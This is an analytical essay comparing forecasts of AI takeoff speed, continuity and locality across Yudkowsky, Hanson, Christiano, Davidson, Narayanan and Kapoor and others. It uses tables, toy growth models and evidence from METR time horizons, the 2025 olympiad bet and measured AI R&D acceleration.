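| Methods | Large language models | Researchers develop a new capability |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Companies turn the capability into a useful product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Users learn what the product is good for |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and working practices change |

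Faster research may not help much. Suppose a new capability takes two years to become a product, people then need three years to learn to use it, and organisations need another fifteen to reorganise around it. If AI made the first step instantaneous, the whole process would take 18 years instead of 20.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most of them may not use it, or may use it only for trivial things. They add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't bottlenecks, because earlier software had already made those parts efficient.

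The example also shows what would prove them wrong. The fifteen years might shrink too if AI could do most of the reorganising, or if new companies built around AI quickly displaced the old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that many of the remaining delays come from regulation, legal liability and the need for many people to agree, which a cleverer model would not remove. Prospect magazine reports that they also cite safety, based partly on their study of attempts to use AI in hospitals. But they describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction". They think many limits on AI's power should stay outside the AI systems, so their forecast depends partly on people choosing to keep those limits.

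### What they say about capability

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. When some readers became more sympathetic to the essay because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, Narayanan and Kapoor told them that this was a mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are relatively few real-world tasks in which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

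Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that good teams already get nearly all they can from the available information. They expect AI to keep improving those tools. Their comparison therefore helps in judging whether people will still have a role, but it is a poor guide to how capable AI could become, because even very capable AI could tie with a human team that also uses better AI.

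The more damaging objection concerns recursive self-improvement, which Alexander regards as central and the essay barely mentions. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the AI field was nowhere close to it, and that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence anyway, because an AI can't remove outside bottlenecks by improving its own design. The bottleneck argument is convincing for a hospital but much less so for an AI company, which can start using a new model in its own research immediately, without persuading customers or changing the law. The feedback loop in Kokotajlo's forecast takes place in AI companies, where adoption is easiest.

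"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges in a footnote that its thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This caveat matters more now than in 2025 because AI does a growing share of AI research. Still, rapid progress in capability wouldn't by itself refute the paper's claim that AI will change the economy gradually.

Other critics think "normal" is the wrong word. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes Narayanan as expecting AI to approach AGI gradually over the next few decades. When machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to mental work, but the critic asks what would be left for them once machines did that too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, but this doesn't cover the case that worries their critics most. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they say this division of labour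 doesn't apply to "superintelligent" AI.

### Cotra's yardstick and the view that there will be no takeoff

Forecasts of AI's effects are easier to compare using Cotra's measure, the number of years of progress in physical technology per calendar year. One year of progress is what humans achieved in an average year over the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, industrial chemistry and spacecraft. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she supposes that AI fully automates the intellectual work in 2028 and describes three views of what would follow.

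| View | What happens to AI | What happens to physical technology |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Better software leads to vastly superhuman AI within months | Little changes at first, then centuries of progress arrive within months, weeks or days |
| Slow takeoff | The feedback loop also needs automation of the physical work behind AI | Progress speeds up earlier and more gradually, but the world is unrecognisable within years |
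| No takeoff | Automated research turns out not to be a big deal | Progress is modestly faster, or AI only prevents it from slowing down |

The last two views differ widely on how fast change will come. Cotra says some people expect AGI to keep economic growth in the richest countries at 2% a year for a little longer, or to add perhaps half a percentage point. After 25 years, growth of 2.5% instead of 2% would make an economy about 13% larger. At the other extreme, she thinks slowing AI down would be worthwhile if it gave people a year or two between the technology of 2100 and that of 2200. That would still be 50 to 100 years of progress in each calendar year.

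Cotra suspects that this disagreement now matters more than the date of AGI. Many people who aren't especially worried about catastrophe expect AGI within ten years, or believe it is already here, but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. Others may accept the same date but expect godlike AI a few years later. The two groups will disagree about whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others, and about whether to slow down. Part of the difference is over the word "AGI", which people with the shortest timelines often use to mean something milder.

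Cotra's own expectations are far from the no-takeoff view. In an interview with Wilbin (2026), *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, she saw a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. She compared this to 10,000 years of progress instead of 25. Most of those historical years brought very little new technology, so the figure isn't directly comparable with her yardstick.

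Her account of the no-takeoff view is an impression of what many sceptics believe, and she names nobody who holds it. Narayanan and Kapoor only partly fit it, because they compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects, which is more than another decade of ordinary growth. In the near term, though, they may expect a figure close to one. They argue that in fields such as scientific research, competition can turn AI's productivity gains into an arms race with little benefit to society, and in the title of a 2025 essay they ask whether AI could slow science.

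### Where the two views stand

Drexler expects continuous progress, but gives no date for it and sets no upper limit on its speed. On locality, he leans towards AI capability being spread across many systems and organisations, but allows that fast progress could concentrate it in one. He does not rule out takeoff, even a fast one, but disagrees with Yudkowsky over whether it has to run through a single self-improving agent.

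Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on society to be continuous and impact takeoff to take decades. They predict that the world in 2027 will look much like it did in 2025. They give no timetable for capability, but they reject superintelligence as people usually conceive it, so Bostrom's measure of takeoff speed would have no endpoint. Their argument bears on locality only indirectly. If AI's power comes from thousands of organisations learning to use it, a lead in the laboratory matters less.

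"AI as Normal Technology" explicitly rejects a fast takeoff, but it doesn't claim that change will eventually stop. The essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's and says "We do not know" about what comes after that.

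## The views side by side

The table below shows where each main view falls on continuity, speed and locality. "Stated" means the author has taken the position explicitly, "inferred" means it follows from the author's other claims, and "silent" means the author leaves the question open. The last column gives the dates of the statements.

| View | Quantity measured | Continuity | Speed | Locality | Date |
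|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Stated: ability of one AI system | Stated: abrupt change, though an underlying measure may be smooth | Stated: weeks or hours, later seconds to years | Stated: probably one project | 2008–2025 |
| Hanson | Stated: world output | Stated: many small innovations, but a switch to a new growth rate | Stated: a transition of about a decade, then doublings every few months or faster | Stated: the whole economy | 1998–2023 |
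| Bostrom | Stated: intelligence of the leading system | Silent | Stated: probably minutes to years | Stated: one project if takeoff is fast, uncertain if it is moderate | 2014 |
| Christiano | Stated: world output | Stated: smooth but accelerating | Stated: years between very fast and explosive growth; in 2026, very rapid progress very soon | Stated: wider than one small group | 2018–2026 |
| Davidson | Stated: share of cognitive tasks AI could do | Stated: smooth, with about a 6% chance of a large jump | Stated: about three years from 20% to 100% | Stated: more concentrated if faster, with no estimate of any lead | 2023 |
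| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Stated: milestones from automated coding to superintelligence | Inferred: smooth and steep | Stated: Lifland's median is one to three years | Stated: a smaller lead than in *AI 2027* | 2025–2026 |
| Davidson and colleagues at Forethought | Stated: effective compute | Inferred: smooth | Stated: months if software is enough, otherwise a slower start | Stated: depends on which feedback loop dominates | 2025 |
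| Ord | Stated: AI capability in general | Inferred: many steps, which may look smooth or jumpy | Silent | Stated: one winner becomes more likely | 2026 |
| Drexler | Inferred: range of services AI can provide | Stated: no technological jumps needed | Silent | Stated: many systems, though one group could lead | 2019 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Stated: effects on the economy and society | Stated: gradual | Stated: decades | Inferred: widely spread | 2025 |

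The durations in the speed column can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Comparing two views at a time on the same measure is more useful.

### Yudkowsky against Hanson and Christiano

Yudkowsky and Hanson are closer on speed than the words "fast" and "slow" suggest. Yudkowsky was willing to accept a foom that took two years. An economy that doubles every month, within the range of Hanson's estimates, would grow almost 17-million-fold in that time. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes Hanson as saying he never disputed that an AI-based economy would grow faster than today's. For him the issue was "the relative rate of growth of one AI system" compared with the rest of the world.

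That makes locality the main disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky. They also disagree about world output, which Hanson expects to grow explosively and Yudkowsky expects to stay near its old trend until the end. Finally, they disagree about whether most progress comes from a few large insights or thousands of small ones.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, and they differ mostly about the period before it. Christiano expects a weaker AI to transform the world first. In his 2021 comments, Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before one that is great at it, but thought the gap might be a month or even an hour. He also expected the decisive system to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on the market, so commercial products would give little idea of what was coming.

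Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how people will react. Christiano wrote that everyone would probably be "freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky was more doubtful and pointed to Covid, when governments left regulators to work at their usual pace and didn't hurry to build more vaccine factories.

Yudkowsky thought little depended on Christiano's test. He imagined a group using language models on Twitter to persuade voters in a few rich countries to open their borders and allow more housing. World output doubles over four years before somebody builds the AI that ends the world. This would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, but Yudkowsky said everyone would still die. The two can therefore agree that a takeoff is slow and still disagree about whether the extra years would help. Christiano cares about those years because people could use them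 to prepare.

### Hanson and Christiano

Writers often treat Hanson and Christiano as holding one view. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Christiano took over the "gradualist torch" from Hanson. Rice asks whether their predictions differ, or whether Hanson's view just adds some unnecessary parts.

Christiano's and Hanson's views differ most clearly in what happens after growth speeds up. Suppose world output has just started a doubling that will take one year. On Christiano's 2017 guess, the next doublings take six months, three months and six weeks, and the whole series is over within two years. On Hanson's view, the doubling time stops shrinking when the economy settles into its new mode. If that happens at three months, the two forecasts match for the first three doublings and then diverge. If still faster modes follow soon afterwards, as Hanson thinks possible, growth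 looks much like Christiano's curve on a coarse enough timescale.

Christiano and Hanson also give different causes for the growth. In Christiano's view, the explosion comes from AI that improves AI, while in Hanson's, faster growth needs only workers that an economy can manufacture.

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Whether Hanson's forecasts meet it depends on which of his statements one uses and on how evenly growth accelerates.

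| Hanson's description | How the growth rate rises | Output growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008: from normal growth to annual doubling in three years | By the same proportion each year | 1.6-fold | Fast |
| 2008: the same | By the same amount each year | 2.4-fold | Slow |
| 2023: a transition of ten years, ending with doublings every three months | By the same proportion each year | 3-fold | Slow |

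All three calculations start from a doubling time of fifteen years. So in 2008, the best-known representative of "slow takeoff" before Christiano may have been predicting a fast takeoff.

Continuity raises a similar problem. In *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020), Sammy Martin groups Hanson with Christiano as expecting fast but continuous progress. Yet Martin defines discontinuous progress as a switch to a new growth mode, which may appear as a sudden change in the rate of progress, and Hanson predicts such a switch. Christiano expects one accelerating trend with no sudden change even in its rate. Hanson belongs in the continuous group only if the switch is gradual enough, and his estimates of how sharp past switches were vary greatly.

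### Similar dates, different takeoffs

Christiano's "slow" takeoff can be moderate or fast in Bostrom's terms. Christiano guessed in 2017 that the time left before output reaches infinity is always twice the length of the current doubling. If AI reaches the human baseline at the start of a two-year doubling, the takeoff lasts at most four years, which is moderate by Bostrom's definition. If AI reaches the baseline when output is doubling every day, the takeoff lasts at most two days, which is fast. Christiano would call the takeoff slow in both cases, because the economy follows the same curve.

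A takeoff can also be slow by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's. For example, capability might rise for thirty years while regulation keeps AI out of the economy, and output might then double within a year of the rules changing.

Davidson and Yudkowsky can agree on how long takeoff lasts and still disagree about whether AI advances in jumps. A two-year takeoff would surprise neither of them. In Davidson's version, AI passes through every intermediate level, and people could see it doing 40% and then 60% of the work. Yudkowsky thinks the same two years might include long periods with little visible change.

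Martin's model shows why abruptness and speed are separate. He starts from Bostrom's formula and writes, in effect,

dI/dt = cI + s × f(I) × I²

Here I is the system's intelligence and c is the constant effort that people put into improving it. The function f(I) is the share of its intelligence that the system can use to improve itself. This share rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve centred on AGI. One setting controls how steeply f rises, and therefore how sudden the change is. The other, s, controls how powerful self-improvement is once it works.

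If self-improvement switches on all at once when I reaches 3, and c is 1, intelligence then reaches infinity after a time of ln(1 + 1 ÷ 3s). To turn this into years, Martin assumes the model applies to the real economy, which doubles about every 23 years. He calls this "irresponsible", but it gives a sense of scale.

| Strength of self-improvement (s) | Time from AGI to infinity in the model | Time in years |
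|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.47 | 49 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 2 |

The growth rate changes just as abruptly in every row, but the takeoff lasts from two years to half a century. When Martin makes the change gradual and keeps self-improvement strong, the doubling time falls from 23 years to nine, then four, then about one. When he makes it abrupt, the doubling time drops straight from 23 years to about one. Even then, intelligence itself grows continuously, and only its growth rate changes suddenly.

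Kokotajlo and Christiano could draw nearly the same curve for AI capability. Sarma and colleagues point out that *AI 2027* may be consistent with a gradual takeoff, since reaching AGI soon doesn't imply a jump afterwards. Cotra similarly says in a footnote on Planned Obsolescence that, in her illustration of a fast takeoff, a graph of AI's cognitive abilities would rise quickly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029, as in the AI Futures Project's model. She plots progress in physical technology instead because it better shows how takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies.

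Their real disagreement has been about how closely the economy follows AI capability, and so whether output will speed up before the point of no return. Short timelines make Christiano's position harder to hold. If a one-year doubling of output began in 2030, the takeoff would normally count as slow only if output had already doubled between 2026 and 2030, which would require growth of 19% a year starting now.

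On locality, Rice's page lists Kokotajlo as expecting one project to gain a decisive strategic advantage without a jump, with a note that his row needs splitting because he has several scenarios in mind. It lists Christiano as expecting neither a decisive advantage nor a jump. Both have since changed their views. Kokotajlo no longer expects a lead as large as the one in *AI 2027*, and Christiano's 2026 forecast leaves little time for output to respond. Any table based on their best-known essays would therefore probably overstate how much they now disagree.

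### Earlier attempts to sort the views

In 2020 Matthew Barnett listed the definitions of takeoff then in use. Besides the views of Yudkowsky, Hanson, Bostrom, Christiano and Drexler, he included some that few people discuss now. Tobias Baumann, for example, proposed measuring how quickly autonomous AI systems take over a share of the world's economic activity. He allowed time to be measured by the pace of economic or political change rather than by the clock.

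Barnett also noted that if world output never doubles within a year, the takeoff is neither slow nor fast by Christiano's test, a case Barnett called "no takeoff". Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for the next few decades probably fits this category, even though they expect AI to change the world profoundly.

Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment, reduced Barnett's list to three axes: locality, clock time and how world output compares with its earlier trend. On the output axis, steady exponential growth means no takeoff, even if someone builds superintelligence. A smoothly shrinking doubling time means a gradual takeoff, and a break in the curve means a hard one. Shah's axes are close to the three in the table above, except that he defines continuity by output. They therefore don't cover a jump in capability that doesn't show up in output, which is what Yudkowsky expects.

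Rice leaves out clock time and output growth on the grounds that the real disagreement lies elsewhere. Rice's page instead compares views on whether the world changes significantly before AI reaches a critical threshold, whether there is an intelligence explosion, whether there is a discontinuity, and whether one project gains a decisive advantage. The first question is useful because it separates Yudkowsky from everyone else on the page. But Rice defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than the rest of the world combined. This makes continuity depend partly on locality, so a sudden breakthrough that every laboratory shared wouldn't count.

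Martin and Eth's *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), part of a project that mapped the main disagreements about AI risk, treats these questions more separately. It describes each view by how its proponents answer four questions.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will there be a jump around human level without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
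| How fast will the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | Ever faster, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling every few weeks or months | Doubling every few years or more slowly |
| Will many projects have comparable AI? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asking separately about jumps without self-improvement is an advance because it covers Yudkowsky's later view that dangerous AI might not need a feedback loop. Martin and Eth also allow an explosion to follow a period of slower growth after human-level AI.

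Some of the answers are less certain than they look. Yudkowsky's entry for economic growth restates his view in terms of a measure that he thinks will show almost nothing. Hanson's "No" on an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. Rice's page lists his answer only as "No?" and quotes Christiano as saying that Hanson doesn't rule out an eventual singularity.

Hanson's "No" on jumps is also open to question. He expected whole brain emulation to transform the economy, and Martin and Eth use it as their example of a technology that might arrive with a jump, because a brain model that is 99% complete probably has far less than 99% of the abilities of a finished one. Hanson's best defence is that if the first emulation costs billions, it will have little effect on output, and the economy will change only as copies become cheap.

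### Is the root disagreement about locality or continuity?

Barnett and Martin argued in the comments on *Modelling Continuous Progress* about what the main dispute over takeoff was. Martin had written that it was between people who expected sudden progress and people who expected fast but continuous progress. Barnett doubted this and had the impression that the two groups disagreed mainly about locality.

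Martin replied that the disagreement about locality follows from the one about continuity. One project can pull far ahead if growth is steep enough for a lead of a few months to be decisive. On his account, Yudkowsky and his colleagues expect such growth because they think AGI depends on a few key insights. Self-improvement would then be an all-or-nothing ability, and the first project to get it would pull far ahead of the others.

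The number of missing insights connects the questions of continuity and locality. Martin and Eth later suggested that AI might need anything from no further breakthroughs to more than a hundred. If only one or two remain and they are all about the same size, the last will cover much of the remaining distance, and one project will probably find it first. If a hundred remain, finding any one of them won't give a project much of a lead.

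But Martin weakened his case by conceding that a "practical discontinuity", in which one project seems to explode out of nowhere, doesn't require a jump in the underlying progress. He accepted that a jump would be enough to produce one, but so would smooth growth if it were steep enough. If smooth progress can be local, then settling whether progress is continuous doesn't settle whether it is local.

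A jump in capability may not be sufficient for a local takeoff either. If a laboratory discovers the missing insight and publishes it, or a rival steals it within days, several projects jump together. Locality therefore depends on secrecy and each project's computing power, as well as on the shape of the capability curve. Martin and Eth accept part of this. They note that progress might accelerate uniformly even in an intelligence explosion, and that high fixed costs might leave only a few leading projects even if progress is continuous.

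Barnett is therefore right about Yudkowsky and Hanson. Hanson expects a global takeoff mainly because of trade, copying and leaks, which would still apply if growth became extremely steep. Martin's account fits Yudkowsky and Christiano better, because Christiano's case against a large lead rests mostly on the claim that weaker systems will come first and attract investment. Neither question explains the whole debate. Martin suspected a further disagreement, perhaps by orders of magnitude, about how fast progress would be once AI could improve itself.

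### Replacing "slow" and "fast"

Many people dislike the terms "slow" and "fast", and a popular proposal is to replace them with "gradual" and "sudden". "Slow" is misleading because a slow takeoff can bring AGI sooner than a fast one. Suppose AGI needs ten more years of research at today's pace. AGI arrives in ten years if AI contributes nothing until the end, but in a little over five if AI's help doubles the pace of research every three years.

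The comparison assumes that AGI is equally hard to build in both cases. But someone who thinks every improvement is hard may expect a gradual, distant takeoff, while someone who thinks explosive growth needs only modest abilities may expect a sudden one soon. Yudkowsky objected to the whole comparison in his 2021 exchange with Christiano, because the date when superintelligence becomes reachable depends on one's view of how intelligence scales. He thought an accurate graph would show the slow curve starting a bit before the fast one peaked, and peaking later.

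The new terms share a problem with the old ones, because the proposal defines a gradual takeoff by Christiano's test, which a smooth but very steep curve can fail. The proposal suggests applying the same test to AI capability, but this works badly with the usual measures, such as effective compute, which has recently grown about tenfold a year and so passed its first one-year doubling long ago. Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought also use "sudden" differently, to mean a quick handover of research to AI, with or without a jump.

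"Smooth" and "sharp" describe the shape of the curve more clearly, but not how long it lasts. Suppose the first AI that can transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33 operations to train, and superintelligence takes 10^34. Developers who triple the size of their training runs each year would get from one to the other in about a year, without any jump. That takeoff would be smooth but short, so it could feel very sharp to someone outside the industry. It might also still be decades away.

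*Continuous takeoff is a bad name* criticizes the word "continuous" for a different reason. A continuous curve can be impossible to predict, and a staircase with regular steps is easy to predict despite its jumps. The essay suggests thinking of progress as advances that arrive at random, which are rare and large in Yudkowsky's view and frequent and small in Christiano's.

If progress comes from a few large advances, forecasters could have the right average and still be badly surprised. Suppose, as an invented example, that progress averages 100 units a decade. If it comes from an average of 100 advances worth one unit each, the total for a decade will usually fall between 80 and 120. If it comes from an average of two advances worth 50 units each, there is a 14% chance of no progress in a decade and about the same chance of at least 200 units.

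The essay's preferred terms are "historical" and "ahistorical", since people want to know whether future progress will resemble past progress. This is a better question, but answering it requires a baseline. A new growth mode would be historical against Hanson's baseline of two million years but ahistorical against a baseline of fifty years.

People also need to say which change would count as a discontinuity. Katja Grace of AI Impacts says in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* that she usually means one system doing much better than the system before it. A model might suddenly learn arithmetic halfway through its training, but if the finished model is only slightly better than its predecessor, she sees no important discontinuity.

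No pair of words, such as "slow" and "fast", can replace a statement of what is changing, between which milestones and over how long. One person may call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than six months, and another only if it lasts more than ten years. "Gradual" and "sudden" describe continuity better than "slow" and "fast" do, as long as nobody also uses them for speed or locality.

### Limits of the table

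Some rows combine statements that an author made years apart. In Yudkowsky's row, the view on speed comes from 2008 and 2013, but the remark that a smooth measure can hide a threshold comes from 2025. The row fairly summarizes what he has written, but he may never have held all of these views at once.

The table's cells also leave out probabilities. In 2022 Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so a fast takeoff would not have proved him wrong. If someone else had given it two in three, a fast takeoff would favour that person's view over his by only two to one. Davidson's range runs from a few months, which Bostrom classes as a moderate takeoff, to twenty years, which he classes as a slow one.

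The inferred cells are the least reliable. Forethought's work counts as smooth largely because its models use smooth equations, which is weak evidence of what its researchers expect. Narayanan and Kapoor's position on locality is inferred from their claim that AI's power comes from widespread adoption, but they could still expect two or three companies to own all the best models. "Widely spread" can also describe very different worlds, since many AI systems might grow together peacefully or compete so fiercely that little is left for people.

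Some positions have no row because they have no obvious author. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" view, in which superintelligence might arrive a decade or more after AI can fully automate research. People who hold this view may agree with Kokotajlo about how soon AGI will arrive and how much of AI research machines will do, but they think hardware, data or missing theoretical insights will still hold progress back.

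## Which observations could tell the views apart

An observation can separate two views of takeoff only if their supporters would have given it different odds beforehand. Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for such observations and found few. In a comment on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky listed three things he thought more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, somebody spending $10 trillion on training one model, and the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers either, and he expected the $10 trillion model only after people had already faced the main danger from AI. He was happy to bet on fast growth, but couldn't find terms that would pay Yudkowsky much before the end of the world. Christiano remarked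 that worldviews are more often "modestly undermined" than falsified, and most of the evidence so far has had that effect.

### Continuity

Christiano and Davidson expect AI's abilities to improve faster and faster, but without large jumps. In 2008, Yudkowsky expected jumps and wrote that smooth progress up to human ability would count somewhat against his view.

The best-known record of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that skilled professionals do most of the tasks first, and their times are used to measure how hard each task is. METR then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon still fails some two-hour tasks. For example, GPT-5 has a horizon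 of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days since the record began in 2019, and about 131 days from 2023 on. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated it at 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

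Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, which would have taken about 31 months at 196 days each but took only 20. By AI Impacts' measure, AI is therefore about eleven months ahead of its old trend, while even a moderate jump would require a ten-year lead. The comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different tasks. The ten-year threshold is also very hard to reach in a field that moves this fast. Ten years at the old rate is more than 18 doublings, which would take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about two centuries of working time, so the record rules out only an enormous jump.

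The trend in METR's time horizons seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons are much less certain, since a systematic error in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplied every horizon by the same amount would not change the doubling time. However, the doubling time could be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because their times would make those tasks look too easy and the latest horizons would be too short.

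Results on some other tests look much more like a jump. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so the score also depends on the test setup.

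A score can jump while the underlying ability improves steadily, because a test may give credit only for a complete solution. Suppose every task takes 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and a model's error rate halves every two months.

| Month | Errors per step | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 8% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 8 | 0.625% | 73% |

The error rate follows the same trend throughout. On a test with two-step tasks, the same model's score would have risen from 81% to 99%, and few people would have called that a jump. A real jump in ability could also go unnoticed on a test that models had already nearly mastered.

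Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, people can't say that one model was a big step and another a small one. If he is right, neither the smooth curve for time horizons nor the leap on ARC-AGI-3 can show by itself whether AI's general ability rose smoothly. The smooth curve is still slight evidence against Yudkowsky's 2008 view, on his own terms, but hardly any against his 2025 view, which allows for a measure to rise smoothly until it crosses a dangerous threshold.

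### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky gave different odds on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition with six problems, between 2022 and 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem. He wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on steady growth in model size.

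In 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. A prediction market on whether an AI would win gold resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky thought an AI gold medal twice as likely as Christiano did, so by Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano thought a smaller update would be reasonable because neither of them had studied the question carefully. If AI had failed to win gold, the update toward Christiano would have been only about 1.1 to 1 (92% against 84%). Both thought a gold medal unlikely, and someone who had put it at 50% would have gained about three times as much credit as Yudkowsky, who put it at 16%. One reader believed that most deep-learning researchers would have gone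 above 16%.

The bet is even weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano pointed out that it didn't test whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. He also noted that it didn't test whether trends continue, because there was hardly a trend to extend. He had said he would change his views less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, as later happened.

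The 2025 problems also happened to be a poor test. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) cites difficulty ratings by a coach of the US team, who rated five problems at 25 or lower and the sixth at 50, a level that only two other olympiad problems had reached since 2000. Google's AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 the year before. The new models therefore had no chance to show progress on problems between "medium" and "brutal", although writing five proofs without a logical gap, at the first attempt, did show that they had become more reliable. AI has since gone far beyond olympiad mathematics, but that can't settle a bet that ended in 2025.

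### Speed inside AI companies

Christiano and Davidson expected AI to speed up AI research well before it could do all of it. Yudkowsky's 2008 account left little room for such a period, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. The best evidence on the question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

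A small METR team spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic is improving its models. They examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and they interviewed about fifteen people. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

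The result depends on the analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analytical choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls that estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

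The measured acceleration also concerns tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can therefore train models intensively. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's latest tests required models to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which research to do next is more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

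If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better software and more computing power. If each used to supply half the progress and only software has sped up, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Better software in turn depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, tripling the pace of software improvement takes nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace. Allowing for uncertainty at each step, Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers now work as if they had ten days for every actual day.

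Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which fits Cotra's guess. But METR (2026) had warned in May, in a review of an earlier survey at the company, that the small sample and the wording of the questions made such answers weak evidence. Code output is also hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if people spent half their time on other work and that work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double the amount of useful code. A much larger rise would suggest that other work isn't a strict bottleneck. A sceptic can answer that the team may be testing more ideas in code without finding good ones any more often than before.

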